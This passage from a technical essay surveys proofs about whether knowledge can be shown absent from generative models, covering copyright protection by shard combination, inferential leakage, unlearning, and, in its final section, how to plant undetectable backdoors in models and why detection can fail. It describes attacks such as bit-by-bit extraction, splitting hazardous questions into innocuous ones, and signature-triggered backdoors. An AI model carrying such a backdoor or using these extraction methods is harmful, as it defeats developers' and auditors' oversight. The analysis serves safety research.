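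If Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, k limits only the average log-ratio between p's probabilities and the safe model's. If p produces the forbidden text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the safe model, the divergence can be only 0.32 bits even though p produces the text about ten billion times as often as the safe model does. Vyas and colleagues therefore prove a similar bound for this divergence only if the log-ratio is rarely far from its average. In this example it is far from its average 1% of the time, so their bound still allows p to produce the forbidden text that often.

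### Combining models trained on separate shards

Retraining once for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the dataset into two shards and train one model on each. If every work appears in only one training example, at least one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as its safe model. The developer then releases a combination of the two:

> p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x)

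Here q₁ and q₂ are the shard models, and dividing by Z(x), the sum of the minima, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the minimum is never larger than either q, p(y|x) is at most 1/Z(x) times the probability under either model. The combination is therefore near access-free on prompt x with k = log₂(1/Z(x)).

For example, suppose each shard contains one passage that its model has memorised and repeats half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically:

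| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from shard 1 | 50% | 2^−40 | 2^−40 | 2^−39 |
| Passage from shard 2 | 2^−40 | 50% | 2^−40 | 2^−39 |
| Anything else | almost 50% | almost 50% | almost 50% | almost 100% |

Z is about ½, so k is about one bit. Both shard models copy constantly, yet their combination hardly ever does.

The construction fails when the same passage is in both shards. Both models then repeat it half the time, so the minimum is also 50% and the combination copies as often as they do. If the models are otherwise identical, k is zero. The event bound still holds, but it compares the combination with a "safe" model that has memorised the passage. If a work appears in at most m training examples, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one must lack it. A passage quoted on a thousand websites could require 1,001 shards, each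 with about a thousandth of the data.

In an image experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a standard dataset, until they made up about 2% of it, and put each picture in a different shard. They sampled from a model trained on everything and discarded any output that was more than 2^500 times as likely under that model as under at least one shard model. This removed 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The proven k was just under 501 bits, which is large, but they estimate that a safe model would produce a particular image with a probability of around 2^−7680, so the bound on an exact copy is still below 2^−7000. The estimate doesn't cover recognisable near-copies, which together are much more likely than an exact copy.

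### How a near access-free model can still copy

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that a model can meet these guarantees and still give its users verbatim copies. His first counterexample exploits the division by Z(x). Suppose the training algorithm stores each work in a table under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The model outputs a work when the prompt matches its description, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model.

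The developer now splits the data and combines the models as above. A user enters the description of a poem that is only in shard 1, and no other work has the same description. The first model outputs the poem with probability 1 and everything else with probability 0. The second model was not trained on the poem and gives it a probability of, say, 2^−1000. The minimum is therefore 2^−1000 for the poem and zero for every other output. Z(x) is also 2^−1000, and dividing by it gives the poem a probability of 1.

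This doesn't contradict the theorem, because k is 1,000 bits on this prompt. A developer could stop this attack by making the model refuse whenever k exceeds a fixed limit.

The second counterexample works with a fixed limit, however small. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, so it reveals nothing about the training data. The model under test answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of its training data. Each answer has probability 1, compared with ½ under the safe model, so k = 1. A user can copy out a 1,000-character text with 8,000 prompts by asking for each bit in turn. With k = 0.1, the model can give the right bit 53.6% of the time, and the user can identify that bit with 99% confidence by repeating the prompt about a thousand times and taking the majority answer.

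In both cases the user follows a fixed procedure that works for any dataset, so the user cannot have known the text beforehand. Cohen calls such training *tainted* and argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection must exclude it.

The training algorithms are contrived, so the proofs don't show that ordinary training has this effect. Cohen also discusses an attack on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who used the caption of a protected image as a prompt. A single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and choosing the closest match from many attempts raised this to 13.64%. An attacker needs the original to identify the closest match, so Cohen considers the single-attempt rate more important. He considers the attack good evidence of a weakness, although the researchers tested a modified version of Vyas and colleagues' algorithm.

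### What the clean-room definition asks of the user

Cohen's replacement looks at the finished work that a user produces after any number of prompts. It compares the real situation with an imaginary "clean room", where the same user works with a model trained without a particular work c and without anything derived from it. The definition has two parts:

- A user is *β-blameless* if, for every c and whatever the user already knows, the finished work has a probability of at most β in the clean room of resembling c or any protected work that the dataset doesn't draw on.
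- Training is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work in the real situation.

Under mild assumptions, this excludes tainted training. Cohen proves that differentially private training satisfies the definition if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. If the dataset draws on N protected works, the guarantee holds for

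> κ ≥ (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the real risk can be about 30 million times β. A novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of copying would need a β of about 3 × 10^−17, and a wedding-toast writer who accepts a 10% risk would need about 3 × 10^−9. Cohen gives 10^−15 and 10^−6 for these cases, but those values don't satisfy his formula. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9. The formula limits the risk to 3% at 10^−9 and gives no limit at 10^−6.

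The user therefore has to avoid copying even from books they know well, and nobody, including the user, can check whether they would. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can do this, beyond observing that they do it every day. He also considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to pretrain a large model, though one with tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning seems feasible.

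Blamelessness is a poor fit for hazardous knowledge, because someone who wants a synthesis route is trying to obtain it and will use any outside help. The differential privacy inequality behind the theorem covers such people, but as before, it weakens with every document that contains the knowledge. A golden dataset can still repeat the knowledge, because ten textbooks can explain the same reaction in different words without deriving from one another, and the dataset may include all ten.

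### From copied text to hazardous knowledge

The event bound applies to any set of outputs, such as every text that would help someone make a weapon, and nobody has to list the set. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses this property to combine several models when at least s of them are safe but nobody knows which. The algorithm draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it rejects every candidate in a fixed number of rounds, it refuses to answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most the number of rounds times the average risk of the s safest models. With eight rounds and a risk of 2^−40 for each safe model, the bound is 2^−37.

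As with any reference model, the developer also needs an upper bound on how often the safe model produces an unsafe output. For a particular passage, the developer can compute the chance of an exact copy from the model's token probabilities. A working synthesis route can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities, so the developer would have to sample answers and have experts judge them. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 2^−40 would take more than three trillion samples, with no working route among them.

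Counting all paraphrases of an output together leaves the factor 2^k unchanged but can make the safe model's probability much larger. Suppose a safe model gives each wording of a route a probability of 2^−300, and there are 2^260 such wordings, so it produces the route in some form with probability 2^−40. With k = 100, a particular wording has a probability of at most 2^−200, but the bound for the route is 2^60, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit its probability. Large values of k that are acceptable for copied text may therefore give no protection for its meaning.

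Short answers are also hard to protect. A safe model that guesses at random produces a one-bit secret half the time, so even a small k allows the model under test to produce it every time. Kalai and colleagues observed this in a simulation with hidden messages of 1 to 16 bits, where their algorithm suppressed long messages much more than short ones. They also prove that an answer can leak at most log₂(r + 1) bits of a hidden message, where r is the number of rounds, but these amounts add up over repeated prompts. They note that some harms arise only from several interactions and don't correspond to any set of single outputs. For example, a user might get a procedure one harmless-looking step at a time.

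Near access-freeness lets facts through by design, because copyright protects only how an author expresses them. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can pass. It combines Llama 3.1 70B, which can recite passages from novels, with a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the method chooses the next-token distribution closest to Llama's whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the small model's stays within a limit. The paper tests limits averaging from 0.1 to 20 per token, which allow a total divergence of 20 to 4,000 over 200 tokens.

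At settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, up to 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the small safe model alone. The combination therefore supplied many facts that the safe model did not, while copying far less text. The test used harmless biographies, but the method does not distinguish those facts from hazardous ones. A tighter limit would let fewer facts through and make the model less useful.

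None of these bounds applies to someone who has the weights. Vyas and colleagues state that a protected model may contain a full description of its training data, because their guarantee covers only its outputs. In the example with two shards, anyone who obtains the files can run the first model alone and get the memorised passage half the time. *Anchored Decoding* leaves Llama's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run Llama without the small model.

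Keeping the protected material out of the weights avoids this problem. *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) uses a public image generator that retrieves private pictures from a separate store and blends their influence into its output under a near access-free guarantee. The owner can make the system forget a picture by deleting it from the store, because the generator never trained on it. The method therefore can't remove knowledge that a language model has already learned.

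## What the extractor already knows: the Dalenius impossibility

A bound on a model's outputs doesn't limit what people can work out by combining those outputs with what they already know. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, because statistical agencies publish averages computed from confidential records. In 1977 Tore Dalenius set the goal that access to a statistical database should not let anybody learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, an overview of the field, describes this as a warning against "inferential disclosure".

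The goal closely resembles semantic security, which modern encryption achieves. But *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that no useful database can meet this goal, because of auxiliary information. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gave a fuller version of the proof.

### Terry Gross's height

Suppose that Terry Gross's exact height is secret, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That tells them little until they look up the average. If it is 66 inches, they learn that she is 64 inches tall.

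This can happen even if Terry Gross isn't in the database, so deleting her record wouldn't protect her. Publishing nothing, or only random numbers, could protect her, but then the database would be useless.

### From the example to a theorem

Dwork and Naor define usefulness by assuming a string w of answers to questions about the data. Users can learn w from the published output but cannot guess it beforehand. The *min-entropy* of w, −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value, measures how hard w is to guess. If w has 160 bits of min-entropy, the best single guess is right with probability 2^−160.

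A *privacy breach* is any string that a fixed test accepts as revealing something sensitive about the database. With probability at least 1 − γ, the database has an ℓ-bit breach y, so it contains something to hide. Someone who sees the published output but has no side information finds a breach with probability at most μ, so the publication method gives some protection.

The side information comes from a generator, a program that reads the whole database and writes a string z. An adversary receives z and the published output, while a simulator receives only z. Dalenius's goal would require the simulator to do about as well as the adversary for every possible generator.

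The generator uses a *randomness extractor*, a function Ext that turns a hard-to-guess string and a short random seed s into bits that are almost uniformly random. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with extractors that get knowledge out of a model.) It computes r = Ext(w, s) and writes

> z = (s, y ⊕ r)

where ⊕ is XOR. Here r acts as a one-time pad, a random string that completely hides any message XORed with it. To the simulator, y ⊕ r looks like noise. The adversary learns w from the database, computes r from w and s, and XORs it with the second part of z to get y.

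This works only if r still looks random to someone who knows y, since w and y come from the same database. Dwork assumes that w stays hard enough to guess given y. Dwork and Naor derive this by requiring w to have at least 3ℓ + Υ bits of min-entropy, where Υ is about 2 log₂(1/η) and η is how far r may be from uniform.

To see why this is enough, suppose that y left fewer than ℓ + Υ bits of min-entropy in w. Someone without the database could then guess y at random, with a 2^−ℓ chance of being right, and use it to guess w correctly with probability above 2^−(ℓ+Υ). If such a y occurred with probability above 2^−ℓ, the overall chance of guessing w would exceed 2^−(3ℓ+Υ), which contradicts the requirement.

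The adversary's success rate therefore exceeds the simulator's by at least

> 1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ)

For a 40-bit secret and an η of one in a million, w must have about 160 bits of min-entropy. If γ is 1% and μ is 0.1%, the adversary succeeds at least 99% of the time, while the simulator succeeds at most about 0.1% of the time.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't avoid the impossibility as long as they stay roughly right. The generator doesn't have the exact noisy answers the adversary will receive, but it can query the database as an ordinary user would and get its own noisy copy of w. A *fuzzy extractor* turns that copy into a pad r and a public string p, and anyone with a similar enough copy can use p to rebuild r. The string p doesn't reveal the secret, because the generator computed it from answers that the database would release anyway. The gap between adversary and simulator stays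 the same, though w needs enough extra entropy to offset what p reveals.

Encryption avoids the problem because the message's recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. The ciphertext is useless to the eavesdropper, and even someone who knows the message can't predict the ciphertext, so they can't use it as a pad. But a database's legitimate user and its adversary can be the same person.

### The same argument for removed knowledge

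Let h be the knowledge that a developer has removed, written as ℓ bits. Let u be useful facts that the model M still supplies, such as the answers to many ordinary questions. Assume that u has at least ℓ + 2 log₂(1/η) bits of min-entropy for somebody who has no access to M, even if they know h. The extractor starts with

> z = (s, h ⊕ Ext(u, s))

Without M, Ext(u, s) is within η of uniform for every value of h. XORing a uniform string with a fixed h leaves it uniform, so z has almost the same distribution whatever h is. Having z therefore raises anyone's chance of guessing h by at most η.

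With M, the extractor asks for u, computes Ext(u, s), and recovers h:

> (h ⊕ Ext(u, s)) ⊕ Ext(u, s) = h

For example, if h is 0110 and Ext(u, s) is 1011, the extractor starts with 1101. That string alone fits all sixteen possible values of h equally well. Once the extractor gets u from M, it XORs 1101 with 1011 and gets 0110.

M's weights can be independent of h, so that I(M;h) = 0, and z alone is almost independent of h. But M and z together determine h, just as two coin flips together determine whether they match. So a claim of absence that covers all side information and uses an extractor without any model as its baseline fails for every model that supplies enough hard-to-guess facts, even one that never trained on h.

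The argument applies only if the baseline extractor can't get u from other sources within its limits on access and computation. If u is in an encyclopedia, for example, the extractor can look it up and recover h without M, so M adds nothing.

Comparing M with a reference model R changes the result. If R also supplies u, a simulator with the same z can get u from R and recover h. The extractor with M and the simulator with R then both succeed every time, so the difference between their success rates is zero. The earlier guarantee from indistinguishability still holds, provided that the tests also receive z.

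The impossibility therefore doesn't rule out the reference-relative definition, but the definition guarantees less, since the extractor obtains h with either model. Dwork responded to the impossibility with differential privacy, which also gives a relative guarantee. An attacker may still learn Terry Gross's height, but the probability is nearly the same whether or not her record is in the database.

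Side information also affects the weaker version of the simulation definition, which concerns only the target. In the earlier example, M can supply last week's news and R can't. An extractor that starts with h XORed with a pad made from the news can recover h from M but not from R, so M fails the test for h only because it supplies harmless news. A claim that covers all side information therefore requires R to be able to supply everything M can that is sufficiently hard to guess. A developer who wants to make a claim about h alone has to specify which side information it covers.

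### How contrived is the side information?

Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". They note that the attack needs little computation, because the generator only has to find the secret and imitate an ordinary user. But whoever creates z must know h, and could just tell the extractor h or encrypt it with a password. The XOR string is therefore not much of a threat in practice, but it rules out any proof that covers all side information for a useful model.

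People more often have part of the knowledge they need. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and each step has four plausible versions, only one of which works. The model supplies the right version of one step, which happens to be ordinary science that the developer had good reason to keep. A novice knows none of the steps, and an expert knows the other nine:

| Extractor | Chance of success without the model | With the model | Gain |
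|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 262,144 | 0.0003 percentage points |
| Expert | 25% | 100% | 75 percentage points |

The model quadruples both people's chances. An auditor who tested it only with novices would find almost no gain and would miss the expert's large one.

Retrieved documents can have the same effect. A document might describe a procedure as a familiar one with a single change. A reader who doesn't know the familiar procedure can't use that description alone, but could use it if a model explained the familiar procedure, which seems harmless on its own. If the developer lets the model search the web, the claim of absence has to cover the model together with the documents it may find.

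A user can also reintroduce the removed material through the prompt, which Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task or concept from its prompt without any change to its weights.

In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. A user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped" as well, which would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

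Retraining without the removed data doesn't help, because a model that never saw the concept can also learn it from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can do better, and that developers must also filter prompts and answers. They expect filters to be limited, since whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. Even a refusal may help a malicious user by revealing which recipe is worth pursuing.

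The paper relies on examples and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from a particular prompt. The gain depends on how much of the answer the user supplies. If the prompt contains the whole protocol and the model repeats it, the user has gained nothing. If the user defines a term and the model works out a synthesis from general chemistry, the model has contributed most of the answer. To separate these cases, the baseline extractor must start with everything in the user's prompt.

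### Measuring what someone infers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how a model changes what a particular person believes. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a harmful question and may get it from outputs that are each acceptable on their own.

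Let p(a) be the probability that the adversary gives to answer a beforehand, and p′(a) the probability after talking to the model. The *impermissible information leakage* is

> Σ p′(a) log₂(p′(a)/p(a)), over the impermissible answers a

The factor p′(a) gives more weight to gains that leave the adversary confident. In the ten-step example, the log-ratio is 2 bits for both people, but the leakage is 2 bits for the expert and 0.000008 bits for the novice. The sum leaves out harmless answers, so it doesn't count a harmless falsehood that the model convinces the adversary of, although mutual information would.

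The *expected leakage* averages this quantity over the model's possible responses. A defence satisfies *information censorship* if the expected leakage stays below ε for every adversary in a chosen set and every choice of prompts. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if each single interaction leaks at most ε, then k interactions leak at most

> kε + Σ I(answer j; earlier answers | truth), for j = 2 to k

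where "truth" is the right answer to the harmful question. The sum is zero if the truth determines every response, or if the responses are independent once the truth is known. It can be large when responses fit together like a pad and a ciphertext. If one response reveals u and another reveals h ⊕ u, with u uniformly random, neither reveals anything about h, so ε = 0. Together they reveal all of it, and for each bit of h the sum contributes one bit. The bound remains correct but no longer limits the leakage.

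To define the set of adversaries, the developer also has to specify how each one would interpret the model's answers, not just its starting probabilities for h. Someone who holds h ⊕ u considers every value of h equally likely, as does someone who holds nothing, but only the first can work out h once the model reveals u.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence that meets the bound by returning the model's real response with probability t and an empty one otherwise. They set t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage that any prompt could cause. If that maximum is 2 bits and ε is 0.02, the model answers 1% of the time. Average leakage is low, but an occasional response still leaks in full, and an adversary who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one real response. Keeping the total expected leakage over 100 attempts within 0.02 bits would require the model to answer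 only one prompt in 10,000. Harmless users would lose the same share of responses wherever the developer applied the defence.

Other defences face a limit too. For a user who wants the answer to some legitimate question, the information gained is at most ε plus two further terms:

- the uncertainty about the user's answer that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful question;
- the information that the response gives the adversary about harmless answers.

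If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need exactly the same fact, the first term is zero. The researcher can then learn little more than ε bits, except from responses that point the attacker towards harmless answers.

Glukhov and colleagues also tested whether acceptable outputs can leak hazardous information in practice. A small model put innocuous-looking questions to a larger, filtered one and then answered hazardous biology and chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark. It gained more than a model that used a standard jailbreaking method, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. So an inferential adversary can work in practice. But the gain was measured against what the small model knew on its own, so some of it may be textbook knowledge that a reference model would supply just as well.

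### Restricting what the extractor may believe beforehand

Limiting which beliefs the extractor may start with does not by itself avoid the impossibility, because Dwork and Naor's theorem holds even if everyone starts with the same, publicly known probabilities. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by both limiting those beliefs and changing what counts as useful.

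Their measure, *pointwise maximal leakage*, applies to a secret X and a single released output y:

> leakage of y = max over x of ln(Pr[X = x | y] / Pr[X = x])

A limit of ε on this quantity covers every feature U of X, including any that side information makes interesting. The probability of a particular value of U is an average over the possible values of X. Since y raises the probability of each value of X by a factor of at most e^ε, it raises the probability of any value of U by at most the same factor. If the developer doesn't know the true distribution of X, the limit has to hold for every distribution in a chosen set.

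Saeidian and colleagues prove that, under this limit, no feature U with more than ε nats of min-entropy is disclosed to anyone who initially considers every value of X possible, whatever their other beliefs. If y made a value of U certain, that value's prior probability must have been at least e^−ε, so U had at most ε nats of min-entropy. The result holds across different beliefs because such a person becomes certain of U only if y rules out all its other values, and then everyone else becomes certain too.

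"Disclosed" here means revealed with complete certainty. Suppose 10% of people have a disease and ε = ln 9. An output may then raise one observer's probability that a patient has the disease from 10% to 90%, and the same evidence would take an observer who started at 50% to 98.8%. By the theorem's standard, the output has not disclosed the disease to either observer.

The definition allows a database to release low-entropy features, which someone who knows the population could have predicted. For example, if each person in a database of 1,000 is female with probability at least 30%, the database almost certainly contains more than 100 women, and confirming this reveals almost nothing about anyone. The average height of Lithuanian women is also predictable if the sample is large. Someone who knew the distribution of heights could have worked out Terry Gross's height from the remark about her,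 without the database. Saeidian and colleagues therefore don't count this as a breach. They prove their own version of the impossibility result, in which disclosing any feature also discloses another with less entropy, and accept it for the same reason.

How much a database can release depends on the chosen set of distributions. If the set includes every distribution, every feature is hard to predict under at least one of them, so the database must protect everything and is useless. If the entries are statistically independent, differential privacy with parameter ε is equivalent to limiting the leakage about each entry to ε. If the entries are correlated, as when training documents repeat the same facts, a differentially private mechanism can leak almost as much about one entry as publishing it would.

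The approach fits language models less well than databases. People consult a model mostly for answers they couldn't have predicted, and the definition protects these high-entropy features rather than releasing them. A developer could instead measure entropy by the predictions of someone who knows all of general science. Ordinary chemistry would then have low entropy, and the model could explain it freely. But a hazardous procedure that follows from ordinary chemistry would also have low entropy, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

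## Undetectable backdoors and the limits of program obfuscation

A developer can build a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's behaviour on inputs that only the holder of a secret key can make. The key is a kind of auxiliary information, and the model can give the key holder all of the target knowledge while every efficient extractor without the key fails. Even without a backdoor, a model's weights can reveal knowledge that no efficient user could get by querying the model.

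### A branch that queries cannot reach

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as changing a few digits of the loan amount. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the changed ones are far too rare to appear in the sample.

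A simple backdoor would use a password. If the model behaves differently only on inputs that contain a random 128-bit string, someone who makes a billion guesses has about a 3 × 10^−30 chance of finding it. But anyone who can read the model's code can read the password.

The paper avoids this with *digital signatures*. The holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography. The backdoored model contains only the public key. It treats part of each input as a signed message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message,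 and otherwise it answers as the original model would.

Any input on which the two models differ must contain a valid signature, which no efficient algorithm can forge without the private key, even if it reads the backdoored model's code. Queries therefore can't distinguish the two models, whatever the original model was. Someone who reads the code may still notice that it checks signatures.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Nobody without the key can put a valid signature into the training data, so the hidden branch stays inactive, and in most natural designs its weights receive no gradient. The paper also shows how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. When the copies output only 0 or 1, changing one weight changes at most one of three identical votes, which leaves the majority the same, so every gradient is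 zero. But someone who has the weights can delete two copies and train the third.

### A backdoor that the weights do not show

For certain training methods, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that even the weights don't give the backdoor away. One of these methods, *random Fourier features*, trains a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a random vector g and a random shift b, and computes

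> cos(2π(g·x + b))

Training leaves these random numbers fixed and fits a linear classifier to the units' outputs.

A dishonest developer runs this algorithm on the correct data but draws the vectors from a different distribution. They look like Gaussian noise, except that for a secret vector s, g·s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input therefore moves each cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of every unit and flips the classifier's answer. For example, if g·x + b = 0.1 and g·s = 3.5, the unit's output changes from cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81.

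The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. If they are, no efficient test can distinguish the special vectors from Gaussian ones. The rest of the training is the same in both cases, so anyone with an efficient test for the backdoored network could tell which kind of vectors they had by training a network on them and running the test. Therefore no efficient test can recognise the backdoored network, even with all the weights and the training data.

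The paper has a similar result for a one-layer network of ReLU units, under a different assumption. Neither result covers networks in which gradient descent trains every layer, as it does in language models. The cosine backdoor is also no longer secret if someone sees an input before and after the change, because they can subtract one from the other to get s.

### What a key holder obtains

These two constructions give the key holder control over the model's output but no new knowledge. The holder chooses the answer in advance in the signature construction, and gets the opposite of an answer anyone could have requested in the random-features one. To hide target knowledge, the branch would have to output something the key holder doesn't know, such as part of a stored protocol. The proof about queries would still hold, because it depends only on how hard it is to trigger the branch.

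Someone with the weights could read a protocol stored in plain form. But the developer could encrypt it and make the model decrypt it when a prompt supplies the key. Semantic security then protects the protocol from everyone else. If the rest of the model contains nothing about the protocol, the following statement is true:

> No efficient extractor that lacks the key, whether it can query the model or has its weights, obtains the protocol noticeably more often than it would without access to the model.

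But the key holder can get the whole protocol with one prompt. Anyone who claims that the knowledge is absent must therefore specify whether the extractor class includes people the developer may have given a key.

A definition can cover extractors who hold a backdoor key by giving every extractor any string of k bits, chosen after training, and giving the baseline extractor the same string. The string can raise the baseline's chance of guessing the target by a factor of at most 2^k, because someone without the string could guess it with probability 2^−k. For a random 1,000-bit secret, a 256-bit key raises the chance from 2^−1000 to at most 2^−744. If an extractor with the key and the model always succeeds, the model must have supplied most of the secret, and the definition correctly counts the secret as present.

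This doesn't work for short facts, because the string could be the fact. An auditor also can't verify such a claim by trying every key, since there are 2^256 of them.

### Programs whose code always gives them away

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. The ideal form, *virtual black-box obfuscation*, requires that anyone who can efficiently compute something from the rewritten code could also efficiently compute it just by querying the program. If a developer had such a method and released only the obfuscated version of a model, any guarantee against efficient queries would also hold against people who have the weights.

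Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, prove that no method can do this for all programs. The idea behind the proof is a pair of programs, C and D, that share two random 128-bit strings, α and β:

| Program | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| C | α | β |
| C | Anything else | 0 |
| D | The code of a program that outputs β when given α | 1 |
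| D | Anything else | 0 |

A user who can only query the programs almost certainly sees only zeros. Each query to C has a 2^−128 chance of hitting α, and each program sent to D has at most the same chance of outputting β on input α. The user therefore couldn't tell if someone replaced C with a program that always outputs 0.

Someone with the code can tell in one step, by giving C's code to D. The result is 1 for the real C and 0 for the replacement. Rewriting C doesn't help, because D runs the code and checks only what it does. To get a single program that nobody can obfuscate, one can combine C and D and use the first bit of the input to choose between them. (For circuits, which accept inputs of only one fixed length, the full proof replaces D with a version that helps the attacker run C step by step on encrypted values.)

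If D outputs a secret h instead of 1, anyone with working code for both programs can obtain h, but no efficient user with only query access can. This leak is worse than the one from the combined shard models, because every program with the same behaviour as C and D reveals h. With the shard models, a developer might be able to remove the memorised passage by training a new model to imitate the combination.

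Barak and colleagues extend the result to obfuscators with unlimited running time and to those that only approximately preserve the program's behaviour. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, it holds even for threshold circuits of constant depth, which are essentially neural networks with a fixed number of layers and units that output 0 or 1. Considering only neural networks therefore doesn't avoid the problem. A proof that knowledge is absent relative to someone who can only query the model does not in general extend to someone who has the weights, so the developer needs a further argument about those particular weights.

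### What a weaker form of obfuscation can guarantee

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* requires only that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions. It runs in polynomial time, but may still be far too slow to use on a language model.

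Indistinguishability obfuscation can extend some guarantees about a model's behaviour to its weights. Suppose a model M behaves exactly like a model M′ of the same size, and M′ is independent of the target knowledge. The obfuscated versions are then indistinguishable, so no efficient extractor can get noticeably more from the obfuscated M than from the obfuscated M′. The developer has to prove that M′ exists but doesn't need to build it.

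That requires much more than a series of failed queries, because M′ must match M on every input. If one secret prompt makes M output the protocol, M′ must output it too, so M′ cannot be independent of the protocol. The programs C and D with the secret h fail for the same reason, since every equivalent program outputs h on the right input.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A developer who can't find a backdoor in advance might still hope to recognise an input that uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions with yes-or-no answers:

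1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, each with probability ½, and must say which. The defender also gets the function's full code.

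The order of the first two steps matters. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, f could already give an odd answer on it, and f* could be the same function with that odd answer removed. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computation, defending a class is about as hard as learning it. Both depend on the class's VC dimension d, a measure of how rich the class is. Reliable defence is possible if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

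The defender uses the function it received to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from these examples, and uses it to predict the output for the input being tested. The sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the prediction tends to match the original function. The defender repeats this many times and reports a trigger if most predictions differ from the received function's output.

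With enough repetitions, the defender errs with probability at most about 15dε. If the VC dimension d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, that is 1.5%. A network with a billion weights can have a VC dimension of a billion or more, and keeping the bound at 1.5% would then require an ε of about one in a trillion.

The general learning method takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the same approach gives an efficient defence, though sometimes an even faster one exists. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf at depth k receives one in 2^k uniformly random inputs. If x* reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree, at least one in 2^(j+k) inputs follows both paths and gets different answers from the two trees.

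Suppose ε = 2^−60 and the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. Then j + k is at least 60, so at least one of the two depths is 30 or more. A random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree, so the trigger almost always reaches a leaf that deep in the backdoored tree. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function computes its answer.

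If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker then makes a restricted key that computes the function on every input except one, x*, writes the wrong answer for x* into the program, and obfuscates the result.

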